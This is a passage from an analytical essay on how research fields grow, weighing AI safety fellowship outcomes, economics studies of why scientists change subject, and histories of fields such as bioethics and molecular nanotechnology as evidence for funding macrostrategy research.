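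Another MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. Thirty-two people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These benefits are similar to the by-products Dafoe expects from research, so a programme designed to provide them seems able to do so too. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

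*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a rough check of career outcomes by an outsider, covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimates that around 80% of these fellows still work in AI safety. The author judged the profiles quickly, partly with AI tools, and they cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profile. Of the fellows in the sample, 21.5% had done another fellowship before or after, so two programmes could count the same person as a success.

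One would also expect high retention if programmes admit people who were already determined to work on AI safety. Kidd says MATS accepts about 15% of applicants and turns away many proficient researchers and engineers. He thinks the right comparison is with a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes that a mentor will answer her emails. Some of those people would succeed. The MATS follow-ups cover alumni, not rejected applicants.

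MATS's published figures allow a minimum estimate of what a career change costs. In 2026 MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 budget for computing, or $27,000 together. MATS also says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If later fellows do as well, and c is the fraction of those working in the field who wouldn't otherwise be there, then

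cost per additional career ≥ $27,000 / (0.8 × c)

The result is $67,500 if c is 0.5 and $337,500 if c is 0.1. The real cost is higher, because MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and staff. But part of the money funds research. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, and anyone who values those papers should subtract their worth from the total to get the cost of recruitment. 80,000 Hours gives BlueDot's staff size but not its budget, so the same calculation isn't possible for BlueDot.

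### How fast the field has grown

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number in technical work grew from 300 to 600, and the number in policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

McAleese looked for organisations, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. Readers pointed out both overcounts and undercounts. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. An academic objected that the method misses researchers at universities and institutes that don't describe themselves as working on AI safety, and expected the undercount to matter more. Apart Research, a safety group, appears twice in the list, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

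The total is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's claim that nearly 1,000 of its alumni have full-time jobs in AI safety. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that almost everyone in the field had taken a BlueDot course. The field has probably grown since McAleese counted it, but a more likely explanation is that 80,000 Hours and McAleese define a job in AI safety differently.

Some of the growth came from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 of the posts, and all three date from 2023 or later. Researchers and campaigners may have helped persuade governments to create them, but neither a survey of career influences nor a follow-up of trainees would detect that.

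Macrostrategy barely appears in these counts. McAleese lists eight people at Forethought, and most of the other organisations test models, study how they work or deal with regulation. A doubling of the technical AI safety field is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would double the number of people asking which large-scale issues matter most.

### Papers as distinct from books and blogs

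No single research paper appears on the 2023 list. The closest entries are Bostrom's writing (12 mentions), the Future of Humanity Institute (9), the Global Priorities Institute (5), the research group Rethink Priorities (5) and Redwood, excluding mentions of its camps (2). At most 33 people, or 10% of respondents, mentioned any of these.

Even that probably overstates the role of papers. Many people who named Bostrom may have been thinking of his book *Superintelligence*, and a research institute offers jobs and colleagues as well as papers. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thinks the theoretical work he did as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute had almost no impact. But he says his year of internships, there and at two other places, gave him a much stronger sense that he could help and had realistic job options.

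The surveys may also understate the influence of papers. The published list omits influences with fewer than five mentions, so if thirty people had each named a different paper, none of those papers would appear. The coding of the 2020 survey also undercounted the influence of at least one paper, Singer's 1972 philosophy article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Some respondents had read it and later discovered effective altruism on their own, but Open Philanthropy did not count them as introduced through Singer's work. About 4% of respondents first encountered the ideas in a class, more than first encountered them through Bostrom's work. Nearly all of these classes were in philosophy, where students commonly read papers.

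Other people also pass research on. The blog *Wait But Why* introduced half as many respondents to these ideas as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. One of the two posts that respondents mentioned used the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to explain superintelligence. Kidd encountered the ideas of several alignment researchers in a MATS reading group, and he learned more about Bostrom's while preparing an unsuccessful job application. A respondent in his position would naturally name the reading group.

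These results suggest that a typical paper brings few people into the work by itself. They are much weaker evidence about whether research is necessary, since a reading group needs something to read and a mentor needs something to teach. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote both *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, but Hobbhahn and Wu each encountered that work in a book somebody gave them.

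## Statistical studies of why researchers change subject

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to credit. Publication records show what a researcher worked on before and after an event, and economists have used them to study why scientists move between subjects. None of these studies covers macrostrategy, and most concern fields with tens of thousands of members, but they help separate three influences on a field's growth: new results may attract people, established researchers may deter others, and money or training may move people who would otherwise have stayed in their subject.

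### After a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the deaths of leading scientists to test whether they had been attracting other researchers to their subjects or keeping them away. Deaths stand in for an experiment because nobody can remove scientists from their subjects at random. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

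The economists used an algorithm to find articles similar in content to each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, and they treated each group as a subfield. Most were small, with an average of 76 articles by the time of the death. For comparison, they built subfields around papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and were led by a star of similar age who was still alive. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not.

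Relative to the comparison subfields, the star's former coauthors published 20.7% less in the subfield after the death, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The coauthors had written only about a ninth of the articles, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In another version of the analysis, non-collaborators published about 0.4 more articles a year per subfield.

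The increase was concentrated in work that other scientists went on to cite heavily.

| Citation rank among articles published that year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

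Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, although many were experienced scientists. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Articles citing the star's work increased by about 8%, and those not citing it increased by about 16%.

The stars had rarely kept these people out directly. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, compared with 4% after the death of a less-cited star. Their output also tended to grow less where the star's collaborators held influential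 positions. These comparisons are correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

This seems to count against the expectation that one leading researcher's exceptional papers will fill a field. But it doesn't directly test the research-first approach, because the researchers' papers stayed in print after they died and may have been why outsiders cared about the questions. The trajectory-first approach has a similar problem, since outsiders might be just as slow to join a recruitment programme run by the same dominant people. Under either approach, a prominent macrostrategy researcher might do more for the field by publishing the problems she can't solve and inviting people to disagree with her.

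The newcomers wrote about the dead scientist's subject instead of something else and didn't publish more in total, so science as a whole gained no researchers. Macrostrategy could still benefit from such a move if its questions are more important than the ones people leave. But the barriers may be different there. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that subjects in which people work alone or in very small groups, as they do in macrostrategy, may change with less friction. They also suggest that gatekeeping could help a young field, which macrostrategy is, by allowing researchers to build on shared assumptions.

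### Mathematicians in crowded fields

Established researchers can also discourage others simply by being numerous. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied what American mathematicians did after the Soviet Union collapsed. Over 1,000 mathematicians, roughly a tenth of the Soviet total, emigrated after 1992, and about a third of them settled in the United States.

The Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States affected some fields more than others. Differential equations accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. Americans in that field suddenly had many new colleagues and competitors, while those in some other fields barely noticed the arrivals.

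New colleagues bring ideas, but they also compete for posts and attention. Borjas and Doran express the net effect as

change in relative productivity = (ν − 1/σ) × (m_S − m_A)

Here m_S and m_A are the percentage increases in the number of mathematicians in Soviet-style and American-style fields. ν (nu) measures how much people benefit from more ideas in their own field, and σ (sigma) measures how easily mathematicians in one field can substitute for those in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet-style fields grow by 10% and American-style fields don't grow. If ν is 0.3 and σ is 2, productivity in the Soviet-style fields falls by 2% relative to the others. If ν is 0.8 instead, it rises by 3%. Changing fields is difficult, so people will move only if the difference is large, and the direction they move shows whether ideas or competition had the greater effect.

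Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into 73 fields and called the ten with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style". They then compared Americans whose first paper, before 1992, was in one of those ten with Americans who had started elsewhere. In the 1980s, each later paper by the first group had a 30% to 35% chance of being outside the Soviet-style fields. By 2005 the chance was about 50%. The second group's chance of writing in a Soviet-style field stayed at around 20%. After adjustment for differences between individuals and years, the first group's relative chance of writing outside the Soviet-style fields rose by about 12 percentage points. American mathematicians also became less likely to start in these fields, which accounted for 32.0% of their first papers before 1992 and 25.1% afterwards.

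Some of this movement was probably due to changing fashion. Mathematicians in the rest of the world also left Soviet-style fields, by about 9 points, compared with 12 for Americans. Those countries received émigrés too, but fewer relative to their size. Borjas and Doran use that difference to estimate that the influx accounts for about 7.5 points of the American shift, assuming fashion changed equally everywhere. This rough calculation suggests that crowding caused only part of the 12-point shift.

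The most productive American mathematicians, roughly the top 1% by number of papers, mostly stayed in their fields. The average mathematician was much more likely to leave, and mathematicians without tenure were more likely than tenured ones to try a new field. If macrostrategy worked the same way, a wave of recruits would push out other junior researchers but have little effect on the founders. An estimate of how many people a programme adds to the field should therefore subtract those who leave because of the extra competition.

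Both approaches can cause crowding, but someone following the trajectory-first approach is more likely to notice that new researchers need jobs. Crowding may matter less in macrostrategy, at least at first. A sixth person joining a group of five may bring ideas nobody else has, which is less likely for the thousandth person working on differential equations.

### The time and quality lost by switching

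A researcher who changes subject has to learn new methods before she can contribute. Before the Soviet influx, a mathematician who had just published in an American-style field typically published again after a year if she stayed in American-style fields, and after 1.2 years if she moved to a Soviet-style one. This difference understates the delay for a newcomer, because many people moved back and forth between fields they already knew.

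After the influx, mathematicians took longer to publish their first paper in an unfamiliar field. Those leaving Soviet-style fields for the first time had taken 2.3 years to publish in an American-style field before the influx, and took 5.1 years after it. For those moving in the opposite direction, the time rose from 2.2 years to 3.4. Borjas and Doran suspect congestion, with many people trying to leave the same narrow areas at once. After adjustments, the increase was still about a year greater for people leaving Soviet-style fields.

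The earlier calculation of when recruiting beats direct work assumed a delay of two years, which put the break-even deadline at 3.7 years. A delay of 2.3 years would move the deadline to about 4.0 years, and a delay of 5.1 years would move it to about 6.8. The time to a first publication probably overstates the delay in macrostrategy, where people can post a draft online or advise a colleague long before a journal accepts anything.

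Switching may also lower the quality of the work. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers and inventors had moved from their own earlier work. The further they had moved, the less impact the new work tended to have, and this penalty has grown over the decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people to switch, so it can't be explained entirely by weaker researchers being more willing to move.

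A paper's impact here largely means its citations, which are a poor guide to the value of macrostrategy. An economist who leaves a popular topic to study the governance of space may lose most of her readers and still do more good. Both results still suggest recruiting from neighbouring subjects. A decision theorist or a scholar of international law would have less to learn than a chemist. Research-first papers may reach such people without any special effort.

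### Large topics attract more people

In *Charting mobility patterns in the scientific knowledge landscape* (2024), Singh and colleagues mapped articles in physics, computer science and mathematics by the similarity of their content, then followed individual researchers across the map. The movements fit what geographers call a gravity model. Researchers were more likely to move to parts of the map that already contained many articles, and less likely to move to distant parts.

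In the simplest gravity model, the number of researchers who move to a subject is proportional to its size and falls with its distance from their current subject. A subject with 5,000 papers would then attract 100 times as many researchers as an equally close one with 50. If macrostrategy follows a similar pattern, its small size limits how many researchers move into it, and early growth makes later growth easier. That supports investing in the field early but doesn't establish how, since publishing more papers would make the field larger, and so would a fellowship programme if its fellows published.

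American mathematicians, by contrast, left the fields that had just grown. The two findings are compatible if researchers care about what usually comes with size. A subject may be large because it has jobs, journals and good problems, which would attract people regardless of how many others worked on it. The arrival of the Soviet émigrés increased the number of mathematicians but not the number of posts. A funder who brought more people into macrostrategy without adding jobs could similarly create the disadvantages of a large field without the things that usually attract researchers to one.

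### Citation growth after a landmark paper

The growth in citations that follows a famous paper is weak evidence for the research-first approach, because supporters who point to it would be choosing the paper for its success. If a hundred papers were equally good and luck made one of them popular, people would later call that one a landmark, credit it with the attention it received, and overlook the other ninety-nine.

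The same event can also increase interest in a topic and citations to a work about it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when machine learning was advancing quickly. Many researchers would have started thinking about advanced AI in the following years even without the book, and it was then an obvious thing to cite. Citations also don't identify newcomers, because someone who has worked on a subject for twenty years can cite a new paper without changing her research. If that paper hadn't appeared, she might have cited another one that made the same point six months later.

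In the study of dead scientists, the stars' subfields had more articles after the deaths than they probably would have had otherwise. On average, the number of articles in these subfields rose, peaked about two years before the death and then fell. The comparison subfields followed the same pattern but declined faster. Without that comparison, the timing might suggest that the deaths had caused the decline.

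A similar comparison can correct the apparent effect of a famous article. In an invented example, a topic produces 20 papers a year before the article and 60 a year five years after it. If similar topics with no famous article grew from 20 papers a year to 50, the article can account for only 10 of the 40 additional papers a year, a counterfactual share of 0.25. This estimate assumes that the topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Ambitious authors tend to choose subjects they expect to become important, so their topics might have grown faster anyway.

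The best evidence would come from cases where chance determined which papers appeared, such as when one research proposal barely won funding and a nearly identical one barely missed. Without such evidence, a surge in citations is consistent with the research-first approach, but it could also happen if landmark papers recruited nobody.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Funders sometimes try directly to get researchers to change subject. The NIH sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond to this targeted funding. His model accounts for scientists' need to consider who else will apply when deciding whether to apply themselves.

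Myers concluded that getting scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. In the abstract of his earlier working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he wrote that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he described as a qualitatively small difference, required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He dropped that number from the published abstract, so it is best to treat it as a rough indication. He also specified in the published abstract that the amount is "in expectation", so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would have to apply for $5 million to expect $1 million.

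Targeted funding may still be worth its cost. In 2018 Myers thought that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. By 2020 he thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. This is somewhat encouraging for a trajectory-first funder, if she has chosen an important topic and can afford the extra cost.

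Changing what someone works on seems to cost much less when they are still choosing a career. The earlier calculation for MATS gave a minimum cost of between $67,500 and $337,500 for each additional person working in AI safety. That is a one-off cost for a full career change, while the extra $1 million would buy a small shift for a single year. The comparison isn't fair, since a biomedical scientist may have a laboratory and staff to support, and MATS fellows apply because they are already interested in AI safety. But the gap is large enough to suggest that macrostrategy funders should look first for people who haven't settled on a subject, or whose work is already close to macrostrategy.

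Papers may still move some people, even though large grants move established scientists so little. People who find a question fascinating may change subject without being paid to, and a study of responses to funding would not detect them. Myers's result is mainly a reason not to expect many such people among researchers with established careers.

### Training judges in economics

Ash, Chen and Naidu's *Ideas Have Consequences* is about deliberate outreach to people in power. The economists studied American federal judges who attended a short, intensive economics course run by the legal scholar Henry Manne. They compared the judges' decisions before and after the course, using other judges' decisions to account for wider changes in the courts.

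After attending the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and reached more conservative verdicts in economic cases. They also ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. Judges chose whether to attend, so some may already have been changing their minds. If the course caused the changes, the result favours the trajectory-first approach, because the organisers influenced rulings by choosing a powerful audience rather than by writing new papers. Federal judges are appointed for life, so one course could affect decades of rulings.

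The judges didn't become economists, and the study provides little evidence about how to enlarge a research field. Their teachers had an established body of work to draw on, whereas a similar course in macrostrategy would have far fewer settled results to teach. The course was also only one part of a wider conservative legal movement. The effect on sentencing shows that teaching can change decisions without necessarily improving them, which is a serious concern in macrostrategy, where teachers still disagree about what would make the long-run future better.

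## Histories of fields that grew or failed to grow

Histories of whole fields can include what the funders wanted, who was recruiting and what was in the newspapers that year, all of which statistics on scientists' careers leave out. But each field developed only once, so nobody can see how it would have fared without a particular book, grant or scandal.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked for lessons in the histories of other fields for Open Philanthropy, which was then beginning to fund research on the risks of advanced AI. He chose cases that had helpful sources and resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and he read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. His report covers bioethics, cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them), molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement,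 American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. Bioethics is the only case he studied fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other seven are even more likely to be mistaken.

Muehlhauser mainly concludes that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. For research, they include workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres. The John A. Hartford Foundation, for example, had granted $451 million for geriatrics by 2012. Some grants had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the American field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. He also found that fields differ hugely in who paid for them and in how much of their growth came from outside events.

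Of the eight, animal advocacy probably owes most to a piece of writing. Ruth Harrison exposed factory farming in *Animal Machines* (1964), and the philosopher Peter Singer read it and later wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975). When one of Muehlhauser's colleagues asked about 40 current leaders in animal welfare what had originally influenced them, more than half mentioned Singer's book. In the surveys of people working on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky's writing ranked highest among authors, at 11%. But the animal welfare survey covered only people who had stayed in the field and risen to the top. Singer's book also argues openly for changing how people treat animals, so someone following either approach might have written it.

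### Molecular biology

In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation set out to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, the foundation rooted the new field "almost singlehandedly". The historian Kohler gives a more complicated account in *The Management of Science* (1976).

Before Warren Weaver, a physicist, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, Rockefeller money for science had gone mostly into buildings and endowments, partly because the trustees feared seeming to dictate to scientists. One of the Rockefeller boards gave the natural sciences $16 million between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research. Weaver instead drew up a plan, helped to formulate particular research projects and looked for competent scientists to carry them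 out. His programme paid for new techniques such as X-ray crystallography and the ultracentrifuge, and it ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

Kohler finds nothing new in Weaver's idea. Geneticists were already calling for a chemical understanding of the gene, and hormone research was moving from the clinic into the laboratory. Niels Bohr and other physicists were predicting a revolution in biology. During the Depression, people blamed physical science for putting workers out of their jobs, and some physicists and chemists turned to biology, looking for problems that might restore their prestige and keep their research going.

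It is hard to tell how many of the scientists moved into the field for the money. Raymond Fosdick, who appraised the foundation's work in 1934, thought it obvious that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. He meant this as a warning and had no figures. The field's most famous result, the structure of DNA, came in 1953, after the programme had ended, so it can't have attracted the people Weaver funded. According to *A report on scientific branch creation*, physicists and biochemists who moved into the field in the mid-1940s still thought of it as a gamble. Grants probably made the gamble easier to take. But earlier work on genes and hormones had made biology look promising before Weaver arrived, and nobody has worked out how many scientists would have moved without him.

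The historian Pnina Abir-Am thinks the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but did not directly bring about molecular biology, as García Deister (2011) reports in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Ord would call this speedup an advancement, and by his figures, bringing progress forward is usually worth far less than a permanent change.

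Weaver's stated aims went well beyond technique, to the long-run path of civilisation. In February 1934 he told the trustees that physical science had given people powers they could not manage, and he asked whether biology and psychology could become "a new science of Man" that might make human behaviour rational and allow people to breed "superior men". This argument seems to have helped him. Trustees were demanding socially relevant work, and Kohler thinks the programme's early link with psychiatry was probably critical to Weaver's later freedom to fund basic biology. But one trustee complained that the foundation was investing in "remote futures" that civilisation might never reach, and wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime.

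By 1935 Weaver was moving away from psychiatry and towards basic biology. He kept the plan to reform biology with physical methods, but the science of human behaviour that had helped justify it faded from his programme. The decline of the behavioural work was probably a good thing, given what he hoped to do with genetics.

Weaver's way of choosing projects combined elements of both approaches. The foundation required research to belong to its programme, not just to be interesting, and Weaver had defended the programme by its long-run benefits. Within the programme, he backed people who were technically good. A macrostrategy funder could likewise choose the subject for its bearing on the long-run future and the researchers for their ability.

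### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler hoped that molecular machines would one day build almost anything by putting atoms where people wanted them. He outlined the idea in a technical paper in 1981 and presented it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which discussed its benefits and dangers. He later wrote a textbook full of equations, and he helped found the Foresight Institute, which promoted the technology.

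*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005) describes how Drexler's ideas attracted politicians' attention. In 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee that molecular manufacturing would be cleaner and more efficient than any existing kind. Senator Al Gore was enthusiastic, but many scientists weren't. Some thought Drexler's machines would break physical laws, and others resented the attention his ideas took from laboratory work.

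In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, began to promote a more conventional programme. Its official definition covered research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, which includes a good deal of chemistry and materials science. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Muehlhauser, who worked on these cases quickly, mistakenly attributes it to George W. Bush in 2003. Clinton's budget proposed raising federal funding from $270 million to $495 million in one year, according to Lane and Kalil (2005), who had both worked for him on science policy. By 2004 the government was spending almost $1 billion a year, and *A Progress Check* puts the initiative's budget for 2020 at $1.4 billion.

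An article in The New Atlantis, written some years later, found that none of the federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed, or even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed the broad definition of the field, which let specialists attach an exciting name to unrelated research. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* doubts that money was the obstacle. If the machines Drexler proposed can't work, the government was right to spend the money elsewhere.

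Many of the scientists in the new field had barely changed their research. The $270 million was in place before the initiative began, and the National Science Foundation had been funding a nanofabrication laboratory at Cornell since 1978. A count of "nanotechnologists" before and after 2000 would therefore include some people who had only renamed their work. Almost none of the new field's work continued on its founder's questions.

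McCray credits Drexler with putting nanotechnology in front of policymakers. When Neal Lane spoke in its favour to Congress in 1998, he mentioned manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler. But the field also received funding for other reasons. Researchers had learned to see and move single atoms, and in 1990 two of them spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Japan had committed $225 million to the subject in 1991. With the Cold War over, American science also needed a new justification, and economic competition provided one.

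Drexler's long-run vision therefore seems to have helped with politicians but hurt with scientists. Muehlhauser suspects that supporters of molecular nanotechnology slowed their own field by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by dismissing the chemists they most needed to recruit. He noticed the same pattern in cryonics. According to one cryonicist, scientists who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

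Talking about the dangers also had a downside. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines might destroy whole ecosystems, and supporters of the initiative worried about a public backlash. According to another article in *The New Atlantis*, three years later Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative, accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Macrostrategy researchers also write about distant dangers that few people can check. They could easily get a senator's attention but put off the economists and computer scientists they would like to work with.

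### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans generally left medical ethics to doctors. Within about twenty years, much of that authority had passed to philosophers, theologians and lawyers who called themselves bioethicists. New treatments such as dialysis and heart transplants had raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on.

Muehlhauser finds the historian Robert Baker's explanation the most convincing. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so legislators and judges who wanted guidance had to look elsewhere. European doctors faced the same technologies but kept their authority, and bioethicists there remained second-tier experts. This contrast is the closest any of the four histories comes to having a comparison group. It suggests that scholars could take over the subject in America largely because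 nobody else was defending it.

Bioethics had institutes early in its development. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin started the Hastings Center in 1969 with a loan from Callahan's mother, and it soon received Rockefeller money. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that early funding totaled $10 million to $20 million. He thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much resulted.

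The field's written work also mattered a lot. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there was no market for textbooks. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) was already available for teachers to assign. Generations of doctors learned to think in its terms. Dafoe's guess that the written product accounts for perhaps a fifth of the value of research looks too low for this book. But people at the Kennedy Institute wrote it, so the institute's funding came before the influential research.

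Histories of bioethics often give public scandals a large role. The best known is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left many poor African American men with syphilis untreated. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, points out that the study did not come to broad public attention until 1972, three years after the Hastings Center opened. The scandal can't have caused the first institutes, though it may have helped them grow. The physician Henry Beecher's 1966 description of 22 unethical experiments could have played a part in their founding. Stevens looks further back, to biologists who had watched physicists come to regret the atomic bomb and felt a duty to warn the public about their own discoveries.

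Some of the early aims for bioethics were much larger than anything the field went on to do. Van Rensselaer Potter, the biochemist usually credited with the word "bioethics", used it to mean joining biology to moral values to help humanity survive, according to *Ethics and Policymaking* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Kennedy Institute used it mainly for dilemmas in medicine, and that meaning became the standard one. Potter later tried calling his idea "global bioethics", without success.

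Funders encouraged the narrower kind of work. In 1971 a federal health official told the Hastings Center that administrators would not be very interested unless it resolved problems as well as analysing them. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant on genetic technologies, partly because it thought the Center was biased against technology and partly because the Center hadn't produced guidelines. The Center settled into writing guidelines for technologies that it assumed would go ahead. Congress also narrowed a 1968 proposal for a commission on health science and society into a commission on human experimentation, which began in 1974 with a four-year term and no enforcement power.

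The commission's principles led to requirements for informed consent, so the narrower field did useful work. Still, Potter's question is closer to macrostrategy than anything else in these four histories, and the field that adopted his term dropped the question. A macrostrategy group that depended on contracts to write guidelines for AI companies might narrow in the same way. Its researchers would probably be influential, but they might never ask whether anyone should build the technology.

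### The conservative legal movement

Liberals dominated American law schools and public-interest law in the 1970s, and conservatives set out to change that. The fullest history of their movement is Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The conservatives' most successful early effort in the universities was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules.

Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Many areas of law had never had an economic analysis, so discoveries came easily. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school there, recalled articles that a major law review accepted just four days after he had the idea. A young scholar could see how to make a career in the field. Macrostrategy also has many neglected questions, but it has no equivalent of the law reviews, where publishing answers helps scholars get tenure.

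Henry Manne then recruited people deliberately. He taught economics to law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his programme for them, whose effects Ash and colleagues measured. He also organised fellowships that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts. From 1985 to 1989 the John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative funders gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools wanted them. *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (Farrell, 2009) distinguishes this spread through existing schools from Manne's other project, making George Mason University's law school explicitly libertarian.

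The movement's early lawyers did much worse. The first conservative public-interest law firms each served a region and relied on local businessmen, who abandoned their free-market principles whenever state intervention helped their own companies. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz criticised almost everything the movement's funders were paying for. He told them to compete in the universities and stop chasing quick, easily measured results. Many listened, and by the 1990s they were supporting the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had started in the early 1980s, and a second generation of law firms that won important Supreme Court cases.

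The conservative legal movement kept its founders' main aim, although its ideas changed. After years of argument, its members gave up judicial restraint and then "original intent" as ways of reading the Constitution, and settled on "original meaning". Law and economics kept less of its politics. Muehlhauser notes that many of its practitioners lean left or simply want law to be more empirical. As the subject became mainstream, it became more mathematical, which made it less useful to a political movement.

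I think the explicit long-run aim helped. It gave funders a reason to wait decades for results they couldn't easily measure. People could also act on it because they knew which professors and judges they were trying to reach and could see whether they had reached them, whereas Drexler's supporters were waiting for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

Even so, much of the benefit came indirectly. Teles argues that Manne's seminars and the Federalist Society's meetings were able to create valuable networks because they weren't aimed directly at networking. Professors and judges came for the intellectually stimulating discussions. That supports the research-first view that good work draws people. It also supports Manne's decision to invite judges, which a purely academic organiser would have had little reason to make.

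Outside conditions also helped the movement. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a review of Teles's book, connects the movement's rise to the decay of the New Deal political order and to the Reagan years, and treats law and economics as the least important of its three parts. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, takes the main finding to be that legal change needs a supply of trained advocates and judges as well as public demand. Recruitment can provide that supply, but it would probably have achieved less if voters had wanted something else.

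The movement also had corporate money. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the success of neoliberalism, a related movement, may be that its policies favoured large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Most of the people who would benefit from macrostrategy haven't been born, so they can't fund it. Environmentalism grew without rich beneficiaries, but it had small donors and a sudden rise in public concern. The share of Americans in Gallup polls who chose pollution as one of the problems that needed more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

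Teles warns readers not to copy the conservative legal movement's organisations, which responded to particular weaknesses at a particular time. The movement's funders backed many uncertain projects, stayed close to the people they supported and learned from failures, rather than following a grand strategy. A macrostrategy funder could copy that approach more safely than she could set up an equivalent of the Federalist Society for philosophers.

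### The fields without historians

People mostly write histories of fields that others have heard of. A field that consisted of three workshops and an edited volume probably has no historian. Muehlhauser chose his eight fields partly because good sources existed. Two of them grew very slowly, but both had well-known advocates and plenty of press coverage.

Studying only the fields that grew can make useless methods look effective. If 150 of 200 young fields offer fellowships, and 10% of fields grow whether or not they offer them, a historian who studies the 20 successes will find fellowships in 15. She may conclude that fellowships build fields, even though they made no difference. She could make the same mistake about landmark books and inspiring missions. Muehlhauser is in much the same position when he writes that the obvious methods often work, because he can name many fields that used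 them and grew, but he can't say how many used them and disappeared.

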